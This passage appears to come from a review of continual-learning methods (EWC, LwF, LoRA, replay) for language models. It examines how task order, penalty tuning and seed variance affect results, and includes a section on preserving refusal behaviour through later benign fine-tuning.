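Three tasks are few enough to test in every order. Sun and colleagues did this in 2019 with the smallest GPT-2, comparing fine-tuning with online EWC on sentiment analysis, semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom in a sentence) and a dialogue task. *LSEBMCL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on the same three tasks. Neither study included LwF.

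| Order | Fine-tuning, 2019 | EWC, 2019 | Gain | Fine-tuning, 2025 | EWC, 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, roles, dialogue | 50.2 | 50.6 | 0.4 | 52.0 | 51.0 | −1.0 |
| Roles, sentiment, dialogue | 62.9 | 64.7 | 1.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment, dialogue, roles | 24.7 | 48.4 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 24.5 |
| Dialogue, sentiment, roles | 32.8 | 43.9 | 11.1 | 34.6 | 44.8 | 10.2 |
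| Roles, dialogue, sentiment | 31.3 | 35.5 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 37.5 | 4.3 |
| Dialogue, roles, sentiment | 33.9 | 39.0 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 40.7 | 6.1 |

In the 2019 results, EWC beat fine-tuning in all six orders, by 0.4 to 23.7 points. EWC's spread across orders was 29.2 points, compared with 38.2 for fine-tuning, so it removed only about a quarter of the dependence on order. In the 2025 results, EWC did worse than fine-tuning in one order.

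Which task came last explains much of the pattern. Sun and colleagues found that the dialogue score dropped sharply once the model trained on anything else. When dialogue came last, there was less forgetting to prevent, and EWC gained about 1 point on average. It gained 17 points when role labelling came last, but only 5 when sentiment did. The gain may have been smaller with sentiment last because sentiment answers are single words from a fixed set, and a model just trained on them may give them to every question.

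Sun and colleagues' own method, LAMOL, trains the model on new data along with imitation examples of earlier tasks, which the model generates itself. With one imitation example for every five new ones and a separate cue for each earlier task, LAMOL scored between 78.7% and 80.1% in the six orders, so order hardly affected it. Joint training reached 81.5%. EWC scored more than 14 points below LAMOL in every order.

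It is doubtful that the 2025 figures independently confirm the 2019 ones. Li, Li and colleagues state that all their methods use Mistral 7B, which has about 60 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2. Yet their fine-tuning and EWC scores are all only 0.4 to 2.0 points above the 2019 scores, and three other baselines that appear in both tables are 0.3 to 1.8 points higher, but their joint training score is 5.5 points higher. A real rerun on such a different model should change some of the order effects, or at least lower a few of the thirty baseline scores. Whatever the reason, the six-order result rests mainly on the small 2019 model, with one score per order and no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance.

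### Correcting Chinese academic writing

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CL2GEC*, tested whether placing similar disciplines next to each other in the task order helps. Each of their ten tasks is to correct grammatical errors in Chinese academic sentences from one discipline, such as law, agriculture or philosophy. Each task has 800 training sentences and 100 test sentences. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B, in an order based on the similarity between disciplines and in five random orders.

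The score is F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the model's corrections that are right) and recall (the share of errors it corrects), giving precision more weight. EWC and LwF both ran on top of LoRA. The table shows the final average, with backward transfer in brackets (positive if scores on earlier disciplines rose).

| Model and method | Mean of five random orders | Similarity order |
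|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 29.57 (−0.40) | 31.18 (0.63) |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA alone | 32.02 (4.01) | 33.94 (3.00) |
| Qwen2.5, EWC | 32.11 (4.00) | 33.94 (2.77) |
| Qwen2.5, LwF | 33.36 (0.69) | 35.24 (0.96) |
| LLaMA3, fine-tuning | 22.52 (−1.32) | 24.00 (0.78) |
| LLaMA3, LoRA alone | 30.98 (0.64) | 32.32 (2.62) |
| LLaMA3, EWC | 30.91 (0.67) | 32.38 (2.55) |
| LLaMA3, LwF | 30.98 (0.64) | 32.32 (2.62) |

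The similarity order raised the final average by 1.3 to 1.9 points in every row, including those with no defence against forgetting. This goes against the advice to put dissimilar tasks next to each other, which Bell and Lawrence's experiments and much of the theory support. But there was only one similarity order, and its advantage might come from which discipline was last. Qin and colleagues report only an average for the random orders, so the reader cannot see how much those orders varied or whether one of them did just as well.

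The effect on retention depended on the model. With LoRA alone, backward transfer in the similarity order fell by 1.0 points on Qwen2.5 and rose by 2.0 on LLaMA3, and the pattern was the same with EWC. Qin and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's heavier training on Chinese made similar disciplines interfere with each other, while the similarity helped LLaMA3 consolidate what it had learned, but they did not test this. Several figures in their discussion differ from those in their table. For LLaMA3 with LoRA, they report backward transfer of 2.81 and 3.56 in the discussion but 0.64 and 2.62 in the table, though it rises in both.

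Adding EWC to LoRA changed the final average by at most 0.1 points on both models and in both kinds of order. There was little forgetting to prevent, because scores on earlier disciplines generally went up. Practice at correcting law articles, for example, also helps with philosophy. EWC appears to gain 2.5 to 2.8 points on Qwen2.5 and 8.4 on LLaMA3 when compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but nearly all of that gain comes from LoRA. LoRA could also account for some of the apparent benefit of EWC in the T5 experiments, if EWC did run on adapters there.

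LwF added 1.3 points to LoRA on Qwen2.5 in both kinds of order. Its backward transfer was lower than LoRA's, so the improvement seems to come from learning each discipline better when it was trained. On LLaMA3, the LwF row matches the LoRA row in all 18 published figures, including precision and recall. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to match exactly. Either the distillation term had no effect or one row is a copy of the other, so the LLaMA3 results can't be used to evaluate LwF.

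### Four newer models, with the settings stated

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, ran EWC and LwF on four language models in three task orders and published the strengths they used. The eight tasks come from the TRACE benchmark and have little in common: judging opinions in Chinese posts, classifying statements by the US central bank, summarising meetings, answering science questions, solving two kinds of arithmetic problem, simplifying German news and completing Python code. Each task has 1,000 training examples.

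EWC used a penalty strength of 0.5. Its formula omitted the usual factor of ½, so this corresponds to λ = 1 in the original version. LwF used a distillation weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 2. Both methods trained all the weights, with the same settings for every model and order. The table shows the average score over all eight tasks in orders 1, 2 and 3.

| Model | Fine-tuning | EWC | LwF | One LoRA adapter |
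|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 39.2 / 29.8 / 20.1 | 33.0 / 34.3 / 36.9 | 33.1 / 27.2 / 26.7 | 46.0 / 44.4 / 32.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.8 / 23.8 / 13.2 | 17.7 / 22.4 / 15.1 | 7.1 / 16.4 / 12.4 | 45.7 / 41.6 / 45.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 34.1 / 34.8 / 34.0 | 38.6 / 36.9 / 38.7 | 26.5 / 23.8 / 28.2 | 50.2 / 51.6 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.2 / 46.2 / 48.5 | 47.9 / 47.4 / 48.0 | 38.2 / 31.9 / 38.3 | 49.9 / 43.1 / 50.4 |

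EWC beat fine-tuning in eight of the twelve combinations of model and order and scored 2.4 points higher on average across all twelve. LwF beat fine-tuning in only one and scored 6.6 points lower on average. EWC beat LwF in eleven combinations, whereas LwF had beaten EWC in four of the six T5 orders. A single adapter with no protection against forgetting beat EWC in ten combinations, as did replay, which revisited 1% of the old examples after each task.

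On all four models, EWC's gain over fine-tuning was smallest in the order where fine-tuning did best, as in the short T5 orders. The difference between orders was largest on Llama3, where EWC scored 6.3 points below fine-tuning in order 1 and 16.8 points above it in order 3. Across the Llama3 orders, EWC's score varied by only 4 points, while fine-tuning's varied by 19. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention no repeat runs, so much of the gain in order 3 could be due to one unlucky fine-tuning run.

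LwF did badly partly because it learned less. On Qwen3.5, adding the forgetting back to its final scores shows that it scored 7 to 12 points below fine-tuning just after learning each task. It then forgot more than fine-tuning in all three orders. The tasks suited LwF poorly, since German news and Python code are poor inputs for preserving answers about Chinese posts. All the tasks also share one output vocabulary, so the old outputs can conflict with the new labels, as in fake-audio detection. A lower distillation weight might have reduced these problems.

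Wang, Zhang and colleagues state their settings, which is an improvement on the T5 comparison, but they describe no search over strengths for either method. They also don't specify how they computed the Fisher values, and the right penalty strength depends on that computation. The results therefore apply to EWC and LwF at these strengths and don't show how either method would perform with careful tuning.

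The choice of orders probably also understates the effect of order. All three orders end with Python code, so the last task, which mattered most in the six-order tests, never varies. Even so, the average for fine-tuning on Llama3 halved between orders 1 and 3.

In eleven of the twelve combinations, O-LoRA scored below a single adapter with no protection against forgetting. In the 2023 experiment on T5, it had beaten the single adapter by an average of 32 points over the short orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.5 for O-LoRA throughout. The models and tasks also differ between the two experiments, so it is unclear how much of the earlier lead came from tuning, from the suspiciously weak single adapter, or from T5 itself.

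They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to measure how this training affected skills the models already had. The table shows the percentage of these problems that Qwen3.5 solved after the last task.

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11.1 | 49.6 | 4.3 |
| EWC | 11.8 | 48.1 | 4.7 |
| LwF | 28.7 | 23.7 | 30.2 |
| One LoRA adapter | 71.2 | 66.9 | 74.6 |

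With EWC, the model solved almost half the problems after one order and fewer than one in twenty after another. It stayed within 1.5 points of fine-tuning each time, so the penalty gave this skill practically no protection. This would be expected, because the penalty's Fisher values come from the tasks in the sequence and don't measure which weights the model needs for school mathematics. LwF's scores varied much less across orders, and were much higher than EWC's in orders 1 and 3. Its first recorded outputs come from the original model, which may have preserved some of the older skill. On Llama3, however, the model solved no more than 6% of the problems after any order with either method, compared with 22% to 44% with the single adapter.

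## Keeping safety training through later fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Three recent studies tested whether EWC prevents this. It usually helped, though often only a little. None of the studies gives results for both EWC and plain fine-tuning in more than one task order.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety training during fine-tuning as forgetting, with safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second. Safety training always comes first, so only the order of the later tasks can vary. People who fine-tune a downloaded model usually lack the developer's safety data, so they cannot compute Fisher values on it.

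How much fine-tuning weakens safety training depends on the new data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports LoRA fine-tuning of seven chat models with three random seeds each. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs. Dolly, a similar set, weakened it in 18. For both, the rate of harmful answers rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Datasets built around a single task mostly changed the rate by only a few points. Runs that differed only in their seed had rates up to 26 points apart.

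### Four harmless datasets in a row

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on four datasets in turn: Dolly, GSM8K (school mathematics), MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension). They trained LoRA adapters for one pass through each dataset. They tested the models on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers.

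The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over the four training stages and three seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Random subset of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selected subset of the data | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

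The last row shows Bach and colleagues' own method, which trains on the 20% of examples whose loss gradients are closest to the median size. In their tests, the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage. Most of these had very short answers, unlike the long ones a chat model normally gives.

EWC more than halved the harmful answers on Qwen2.5 but made little difference on the other two models. Before any fine-tuning, the harmful-answer rates were 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama-3.1. Measured from those baselines, EWC prevented 56% of the rise on Qwen2.5 and 10% on Llama-3.1. Average scores on the new tasks stayed within a point of those from fine-tuning without EWC on all three models.

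Training on a random subset, with no penalty, did better than EWC on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, probably because less training changes a model less. A method for preserving refusals should at least beat this simple alternative.

Bach and colleagues write that EWC "notably worsens safety" on Llama-3.1, but the figures they cite, 40.2% against 44.2%, show a small improvement. EWC scored worse than fine-tuning on HarmBench, a more varied set of harmful requests (31.0% against 27.8%). The numbers in brackets beside these rates, 6.7 and 3.7, are presumably standard deviations over the three seeds. The 3.2-point difference would then have a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it could easily be chance. Neither benchmark shows a clear effect of EWC on Llama-3.1.

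### Two more orders

Bach and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 in two other orders, both starting with Dolly. The table again shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Method | Dolly, MedMCQA, GSM8K, SQuAD | Dolly, SQuAD, MedMCQA, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 15.5 | 12.8 |
| KL penalty | 11.0 | – |
| Random subset | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| O-LoRA | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Selected subset | 1.0 | 0.8 |

EWC gave twice as many unsafe answers as the random subset in the first of these orders and slightly fewer in the second. EWC was also 3.4 points better than the KL penalty in the original order but 4.5 points worse when MedMCQA came before GSM8K. These figures have no error bars, and differences of this size are common between seeds, so both reversals could be due to chance.

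There is no fine-tuning row for either task order, so EWC's gain can't be calculated. A rate of 12.8% could be a large improvement or none at all.

The table of new orders and the main table probably average their results differently, so the 25-point gap between EWC's rate here and its 40.2% in the main table is not good evidence that swapping GSM8K and MedMCQA cut harmful answers by that much. Bach and colleagues say that their results are averages over the training stages unless otherwise noted, and the table of new orders has no such note, but O-LoRA's scores make it hard to believe that this table reports averages. If O-LoRA's 1.2% is an average over four stages, its rate after Dolly was at most 4.8%. The original order also starts with Dolly, so the rate at that point should be about the same. To reach O-LoRA's main-table average of 23.3%, the other three stages would then have to average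 more than 29%, compared with at most 1.6% when GSM8K and MedMCQA are swapped.

More likely, the new table gives only the rates after the last dataset. If so, the higher averages in the main table could come largely from a peak right after Dolly that later training partly reversed. Methods can be compared within each order, but the difference between 40.2% and 15.5% is not reliable evidence of how much the rates vary across task orders.

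### What EWC was protecting

EWC protects only the behaviour that shows up in the data used to compute its Fisher values. Bach and colleagues do not state which data or what penalty strength they used.

If the Fisher values came from each new dataset in turn, as usual, training on Dolly, the dataset most likely to weaken refusal, would have no penalty. After that, the penalty would keep the model near weights already changed by that training.

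Fisher values computed on ordinary tasks also give little information about which weights matter for refusals. Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and a mathematics problem with probability 0.0001. For a weight that shifts the score for refusing by the same amount in both cases, the Fisher value is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 on the harmful request and about 0.0001 on the mathematics problem. EWC would therefore protect this weight about 900 times less if it used Fisher values computed on mathematics. The same gap probably explains why EWC failed to preserve school mathematics in the TRACE experiments.

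The result on Qwen2.5 shows that EWC can still help. Either Bach and colleagues used data that included refusals, or some of the weights that matter for ordinary instructions also matter for refusals.

### The KL penalty as a relative of LwF

Bach and colleagues did not test LwF. The closest method in their comparison is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original chat model's output probabilities. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) gives a standard version:

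L = L_new + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. The formula compares the outputs of the current model, θ, with those of the original one, θ₀, on the new training data.

LwF's distillation loss is a KL divergence plus a constant, which is the loss's lowest possible value. The distillation loss and a KL penalty therefore have the same gradient when the temperature is 1 and both take the divergence in the same direction.

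Over a sequence of tasks, LwF takes its targets from the latest model, so they would include any weakening of refusal that training on Dolly caused. The KL penalty always uses the original chat model as its reference, which should be an advantage here. But a chat model has one shared vocabulary instead of LwF's usual separate output layers, so the KL penalty can directly oppose the new answers.

Bach and colleagues say their KL baseline needs no safety data, so it presumably shares LwF's dependence on the new task's inputs. A model can keep its old outputs on medical questions and still change its response to a request for malware. The results fit this explanation, since the KL penalty changed the AdvBench rate by between −3.2 and +1.2 points and left the HarmBench rate almost the same, at 27.7%. But a penalty that was too weak would give similar results, and the paper doesn't report the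 penalty's strength.

### EWC and LwF after a single fine-tuning step

Alssum and colleagues tested both EWC and LwF, with access to the safety data. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on either GSM8K, film reviews (SST2) or Python code. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, with the score on the new task in brackets.

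| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 66.0 (24.8) | 6.2 (95.4) | 46.4 (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8 (23.8) | 1.6 (92.2) | 8.7 (8.5) |
| LwF | 2.7 (20.4) | 2.1 (94.5) | 4.3 (18.9) |
| Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5 (22.0) | 0.7 (94.4) | 0.5 (18.9) |

EWC reduced harmful answers on all three datasets, but the rate was still 44.8% after GSM8K, even though EWC was used specifically to preserve safety training. On code, it prevented most of the damage to safety but cut the coding score by more than half. The penalty seems to have been too weak for GSM8K and too strong for code. Someone who fine-tunes on several datasets in sequence would face both problems.

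LwF did much better than expected for a method that depends on the new task's inputs, since mathematics problems contain nothing worth refusing. However, the tested version was unusual in matching the model's last hidden states, the lists of numbers from which the model computes its output probabilities. Matching hidden states restricts the model much more than matching probabilities, and could preserve refusals simply by keeping the whole model close to its starting point. LwF had the lowest GSM8K score in the table. In a test on Mistral-7B, it reduced unsafe answers from 83.7% to 12.5%, but the mathematics score fell from 49.8% to 36.6%. Alssum and colleagues don't report scores from before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the LwF models learned.

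With 10% harmful examples mixed into the new data, LwF's rates on the three datasets were 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%, identical to its rates without any. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match on all three, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. LwF cannot distinguish harmful answers from ordinary new labels, and its rate jumped to 55.6% with 20% harmful examples in GSM8K. The rate for distillation on stored safety examples stayed at 3.5%.

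### EWC over three domains

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on medicine, law and code, in that order, with five seeds. Their safety score averages truthfulness, freedom from bias and the refusal rate on harmful requests, so higher is better.

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 91.4 | 43.6 | 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

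EWC prevented 18% of the loss on Llama-2 and 19% on Mistral, and reduced the average score on the new domains by about 3 points. Guo and colleagues recomputed the Fisher values for each domain, which suggests they used the domain data. Their own method estimates Fisher information from safety examples and blocks changes in the directions that matter most. It finished at 85.2 on Llama-2.

The absolute scores may be unreliable, because an average of 91.4 would require Llama-2 to score at least 74% on the truthfulness test even with perfect scores on the other two measures. Bach and colleagues measured only about 38% to 43% on the same benchmark with newer models, although they tested those models after fine-tuning and may have scored them differently.

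Guo and colleagues tested all six orders of the three domains, but only for fine-tuning and their own method. Fine-tuning scored between 40.5 and 44.9. They conclude that the loss of safety does not depend on order.

### When order changes the damage

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger effect of order. They fine-tuned models on Python code, German news summaries and science questions in all six orders and measured the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench. Mistral-7B started at 52.1% and ended between 57.9% and 76.2%, depending on the order. Llama-3-8B started at 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%. They repeated one order with three seeds, and the standard deviation was only 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama, so the spreads of 18 and 33 points between orders are unlikely to be due to chance.

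The most harmful orders ended with the science questions. On Llama, the science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. Part of the disagreement with Guo and colleagues may come from how they measure safety. Refusals make up a third of their score, so a 13-point change in refusals alone would move it by just over 4 points.

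Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested distillation, though not EWC or LwF. They stored 500 prompts, 350 of them harmful, and trained the model to keep the original model's output scores on those prompts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the rate of unsafe answers over three task orders.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 ± 10.1 | 38.3 ± 16.8 |
| Distillation on stored prompts | 46.7 ± 3.8 | 4.9 ± 1.7 |

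Distillation on stored prompts kept both models close to their original behaviour and removed most of the variation between task orders. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a KL penalty computed on safety data for the same purpose.

Distillation also preserves the original model's faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about 75% of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. Training directly on written refusals and harmless answers cut Mistral's rate of unsafe answers to 1.0%, but raised its refusal rate on those harmless requests from 13.0% to 66.4%.

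## How many orders and how much tuning a fair comparison needs

Before trusting an EWC or LwF score, a reader needs to know how the researchers chose the penalty strength, which task orders they ran and how many times they ran each one.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Researchers usually train through the whole sequence with several penalty strengths and keep the one with the highest average validation accuracy across all tasks. This isn't possible when tasks arrive one at a time, because the strength has to be set before data from the later tasks is available. De Lange and colleagues warn that scores from this kind of tuning may be too optimistic.

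Van de Ven and Tolias argue that tuning on later tasks, even with only their validation data, still breaks the rule that a model visits each task once and in sequence. They saw little value in separate validation sets for this purpose and chose their own settings on the test data, so their EWC scores on digits are best-case figures.

Tuning separately for each order uses even more information, because it requires knowing the order in advance. It can also hide the effect of order. Suppose EWC has these average accuracies (made-up figures):

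| Penalty strength | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 50 |
| 100 | 64 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 71 |

When tuned separately for each order, EWC scores 70 and 71, a spread of 1 point. With settings tuned only on order 1, it scores 50 on order 2. The O-LoRA experiment on text tasks used different settings in different orders for its own method, so that method's scores may have a similar advantage.

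### Setting the strength as tasks arrive

De Lange and colleagues' alternative is the halving procedure from their image experiments, which uses only the new task's data. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the new task with several learning rates. Keep the best learning rate and its validation accuracy, A*.
2. Return to the current model and train it on the new task with EWC or LwF, at that learning rate and the strongest penalty.
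3. If validation accuracy on the new task is below (1 − p)A*, multiply the strength by a factor α and train again from the old weights.
4. Stop when accuracy reaches the threshold, and start the next task with the strength that worked.

They set p to 0.2 and α to 0.5, so if fine-tuning reaches 50%, EWC must reach 40%. Suppose EWC gets 31% at a strength of 400, 37% at 200 and 41% at 100. The procedure keeps 100 and starts the next task there.

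This also helps when Fisher values are close to zero after training. If the starting strength is high enough, the procedure finds a workable strength whatever the scale of the Fisher values.

But the procedure never measures forgetting. It keeps the strongest penalty that leaves performance on the new task acceptable, which may not give the best average accuracy, and the penalty can never be raised again once lowered. The choice of tolerance p also affects the balance between old and new tasks.

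Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, compared the usual whole-sequence tuning with four alternatives. One tuned on the first task only, one on each current task, and two on the current task plus some data from earlier ones. Across five replay methods and four image datasets, no way of tuning was consistently best. On the standard benchmarks, tuning on the first task lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points when the model had to choose among all classes and 0.9 points when it knew the task. Some losses were larger, with one replay method falling from 51.9% to 46.1% on a dataset of household objects.

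These results probably don't carry over to EWC and LwF. The first task has no earlier task to protect, so every penalty strength gives the same result on it. On later tasks, tuning for the best accuracy on the current task would usually favour the weakest penalty. De Lange and colleagues avoid this by tolerating a limited drop in accuracy on the new task.

Another option is to tune on a separate task sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, choose settings on one dataset and test them on another with the same number of tasks and classes per task. They tried 30 random combinations of settings per method, each on five class orders, and tested the best combination on five class orders of the second dataset. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods for class-incremental learning fell short of their published performance. They tested newer methods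 rather than EWC or LwF, but the same approach would suit a penalty strength. It would work less well if the best strength depends on how similar the tasks are to each other, because the tuning tasks may differ from the test tasks in their degree of similarity.

Choosing one strength on some task orders and testing it on others takes less compute. This check still uses data from every task, but it shows whether the strength works when the tasks are reordered.

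### How many orders

An experiment with four tasks can test all 24 orders. Ten tasks have 3.6 million orders and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion, so larger experiments have to test a sample of the orders.

If each order is drawn at random, it has a 10% chance of being among the worst tenth. The chance that k orders all miss the worst tenth is then

0.9^k

| Orders drawn | Chance of missing the worst tenth |
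|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 29 | 4.7% |

It takes 29 randomly drawn task orders to bring the chance of missing the worst tenth of orders entirely below 5%. The same threshold takes 11 orders for the worst quarter and 59 for the worst twentieth. A sample of the required size probably contains a bad order, but not necessarily the worst one.

This calculation doesn't work for hand-picked orders, because nobody knows their chance of being among the worst. Suppose there are four tasks, and the worst orders are the six that end with task D. Three different orders chosen at random miss all six 40% of the time, while three hand-picked orders that end with task A always miss them.

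De Lange and colleagues arranged two of their three Tiny ImageNet orders by difficulty, so those two have this problem. Hand-picked orders are still useful for testing a specific idea, such as whether starting with easy tasks helps. A deliberately difficult order can also expose a weakness faster than random ones, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

### Eight random orders of medical tasks

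In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained T5-base on ten biomedical text tasks, including question answering, fact checking and finding drug interactions, in eight random orders. Their results give a sense of how much a small sample can mislead. The table summarises average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Mean | Worst order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 28.5 | 19.4 | 36.2 |
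| EWC | 48.1 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| Uniform penalty | 59.1 | 51.9 | 69.9 |
| Replay | 60.3 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| Adapters | 72.5 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| Joint training | 76.1 | 75.2 | 77.0 |

EWC beat fine-tuning in every order, by 9.8 to 32.0 points. Its spread across the eight orders was 14.9 points, but running only three of them would have given a spread of 8.7 points on average. Depending on which three were run, EWC's mean would have ranged from 43.3% to 52.8%.

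Zeng and colleagues ran every method in the same orders, so they could compare methods order by order with a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, each difference between them would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test counts how many combinations of signs would give an average difference at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. Eight orders give 256 combinations. When one method wins every time, only two are that extreme, all positive and all negative, so the p-value is 2/256, or 0.8%.

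With three orders, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign test can give is 2/8, or 25%, however large the differences between the methods are. Getting below 5% takes at least six orders, and with six, one method has to win in all of them. Comparing many methods at once requires more orders. Zeng and colleagues recommend testing in several orders and reporting the uncertainty.

Testing more orders doesn't make up for a badly chosen penalty strength. The uniform penalty beat EWC in all eight orders, by 2.1 to 19.7 points. With EWC, the model still lost between 17 and 34 points per earlier task, so the EWC penalty was probably too weak. The methods section gives settings for replay and adapters but not the strength of either penalty.

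The amount of training may matter more than the order. In a separate experiment on the first order, with five passes through each task's data instead of ten, EWC scored 30.5% instead of 51.2%. This 21-point difference is larger than EWC's spread over all eight orders. Fine-tuning hardly changed, at 23.2% and 23.4%.

### Separating order from chance

Two runs in different orders usually also differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of new layers and the sequence of training examples. Repeating each order with several seeds makes it possible to separate the two effects. In this made-up example, two methods have the same mean accuracy in each order:

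| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, three seeds | 70, 72, 74 | 60, 62, 64 | 66, 68, 70 |
| Method B, three seeds | 63, 72, 81 | 53, 62, 71 | 59, 68, 77 |
| Mean for either method | 72 | 62 | 68 |

The order spread is 10 points for both, and the variance of the three means is 25.3. Some of that variance comes from the seeds, because averaging three runs removes only two-thirds of the seed variance. The correction is

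variance due to order = variance of the order means − (variance between seeds / number of seeds)

For method A, the variance between seeds is 4, so the variance due to order is 25.3 − 1.3 = 24, a standard deviation of 4.9 points. For method B, the variance between seeds is 81, and the formula gives 25.3 − 27 = −1.7, so chance alone could explain all of the spread between B's orders.

With one run per order, chance inflates the gap between the best and worst orders. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points and order has no effect, the best and worst of three orders will still differ by 3.4 points on average, and the best and worst of eight by 5.7.

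Joint training has no task order, so differences among its scores give a rough check on how much results vary by chance. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, its eight scores differed by only 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain EWC's 14.9-point difference. But this check is not conclusive, because sequential training can be noisier than joint training.

When computing time is limited, extra orders are usually more useful than extra seeds. Suppose there is time for 24 runs of method A. Running 24 orders once each gives an overall mean with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Running three orders eight times each gives a standard error of 2.9 points, because the repeats only make the scores for those three orders more precise. Continual World's narrow intervals for its three orders have the same limitation. Running twelve orders with two seeds each gives a standard error of 1.5 points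 and still allows an estimate of the seed variance.

### Why the mean hides the worst case

A deployed model has learned its tasks in only one order, so a method's mean score over many orders can hide the risk of a bad one. A method that scores 75% in nine orders and 35% in a tenth has a mean of 71%. A method that always scores 70% has a slightly lower mean but is much safer.

Zeng and colleagues' results include a milder case, in which the uniform penalty's mean was only about 1 point below replay's, but its worst score was 6.2 points lower. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't show this, since it narrows as researchers add orders even though the worst order stays just as bad.

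The average over tasks can hide a failure too. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition*, were concerned about uses such as medical diagnosis, where a model might detect one disease well or badly depending on when it learned it. Their measure is order-normalised performance disparity (OPD):

OPD of task t = highest final score on task t over all orders − lowest final score on task t

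The average OPD is the mean over tasks, and the maximum OPD is the value for the worst-affected task. A made-up example:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 30 |
| Task B | 70 | 80 | 72 | 10 |
| Task C | 62 | 82 | 75 | 20 |
| Average accuracy | 74 | 74 | 74 | |

The order spread is zero, but the average OPD is 20 points and the maximum is 30.

Yoon and colleagues tested EWC and other methods on CIFAR-100, divided into either 10 tasks of 10 classes or 20 tasks of 5 related classes. They ran each of five task orders three times. They call the orders random, although the first takes the tasks in numerical order. The table gives percentages, with OPD as average / maximum.

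| Method | Accuracy, 10 tasks | OPD, 10 tasks | Accuracy, 20 tasks | OPD, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 63.8 | 1.0 / 2.2 | 61.0 | 2.3 / 3.3 |
| Uniform penalty | 48.7 | 8.6 / 17.8 | 41.4 | 8.6 / 20.1 |
| EWC | 53.7 | 7.1 / 15.4 | 47.8 | 9.8 / 16.9 |
| Progress & Compress | 53.5 | 6.6 / 11.8 | 48.4 | 9.1 / 20.9 |
| Dynamically expandable network | 57.4 | 8.3 / 13.7 | 51.1 | 5.4 / 10.3 |
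| Yoon and colleagues' method | 60.7 | 1.8 / 3.4 | 56.8 | 2.9 / 5.7 |

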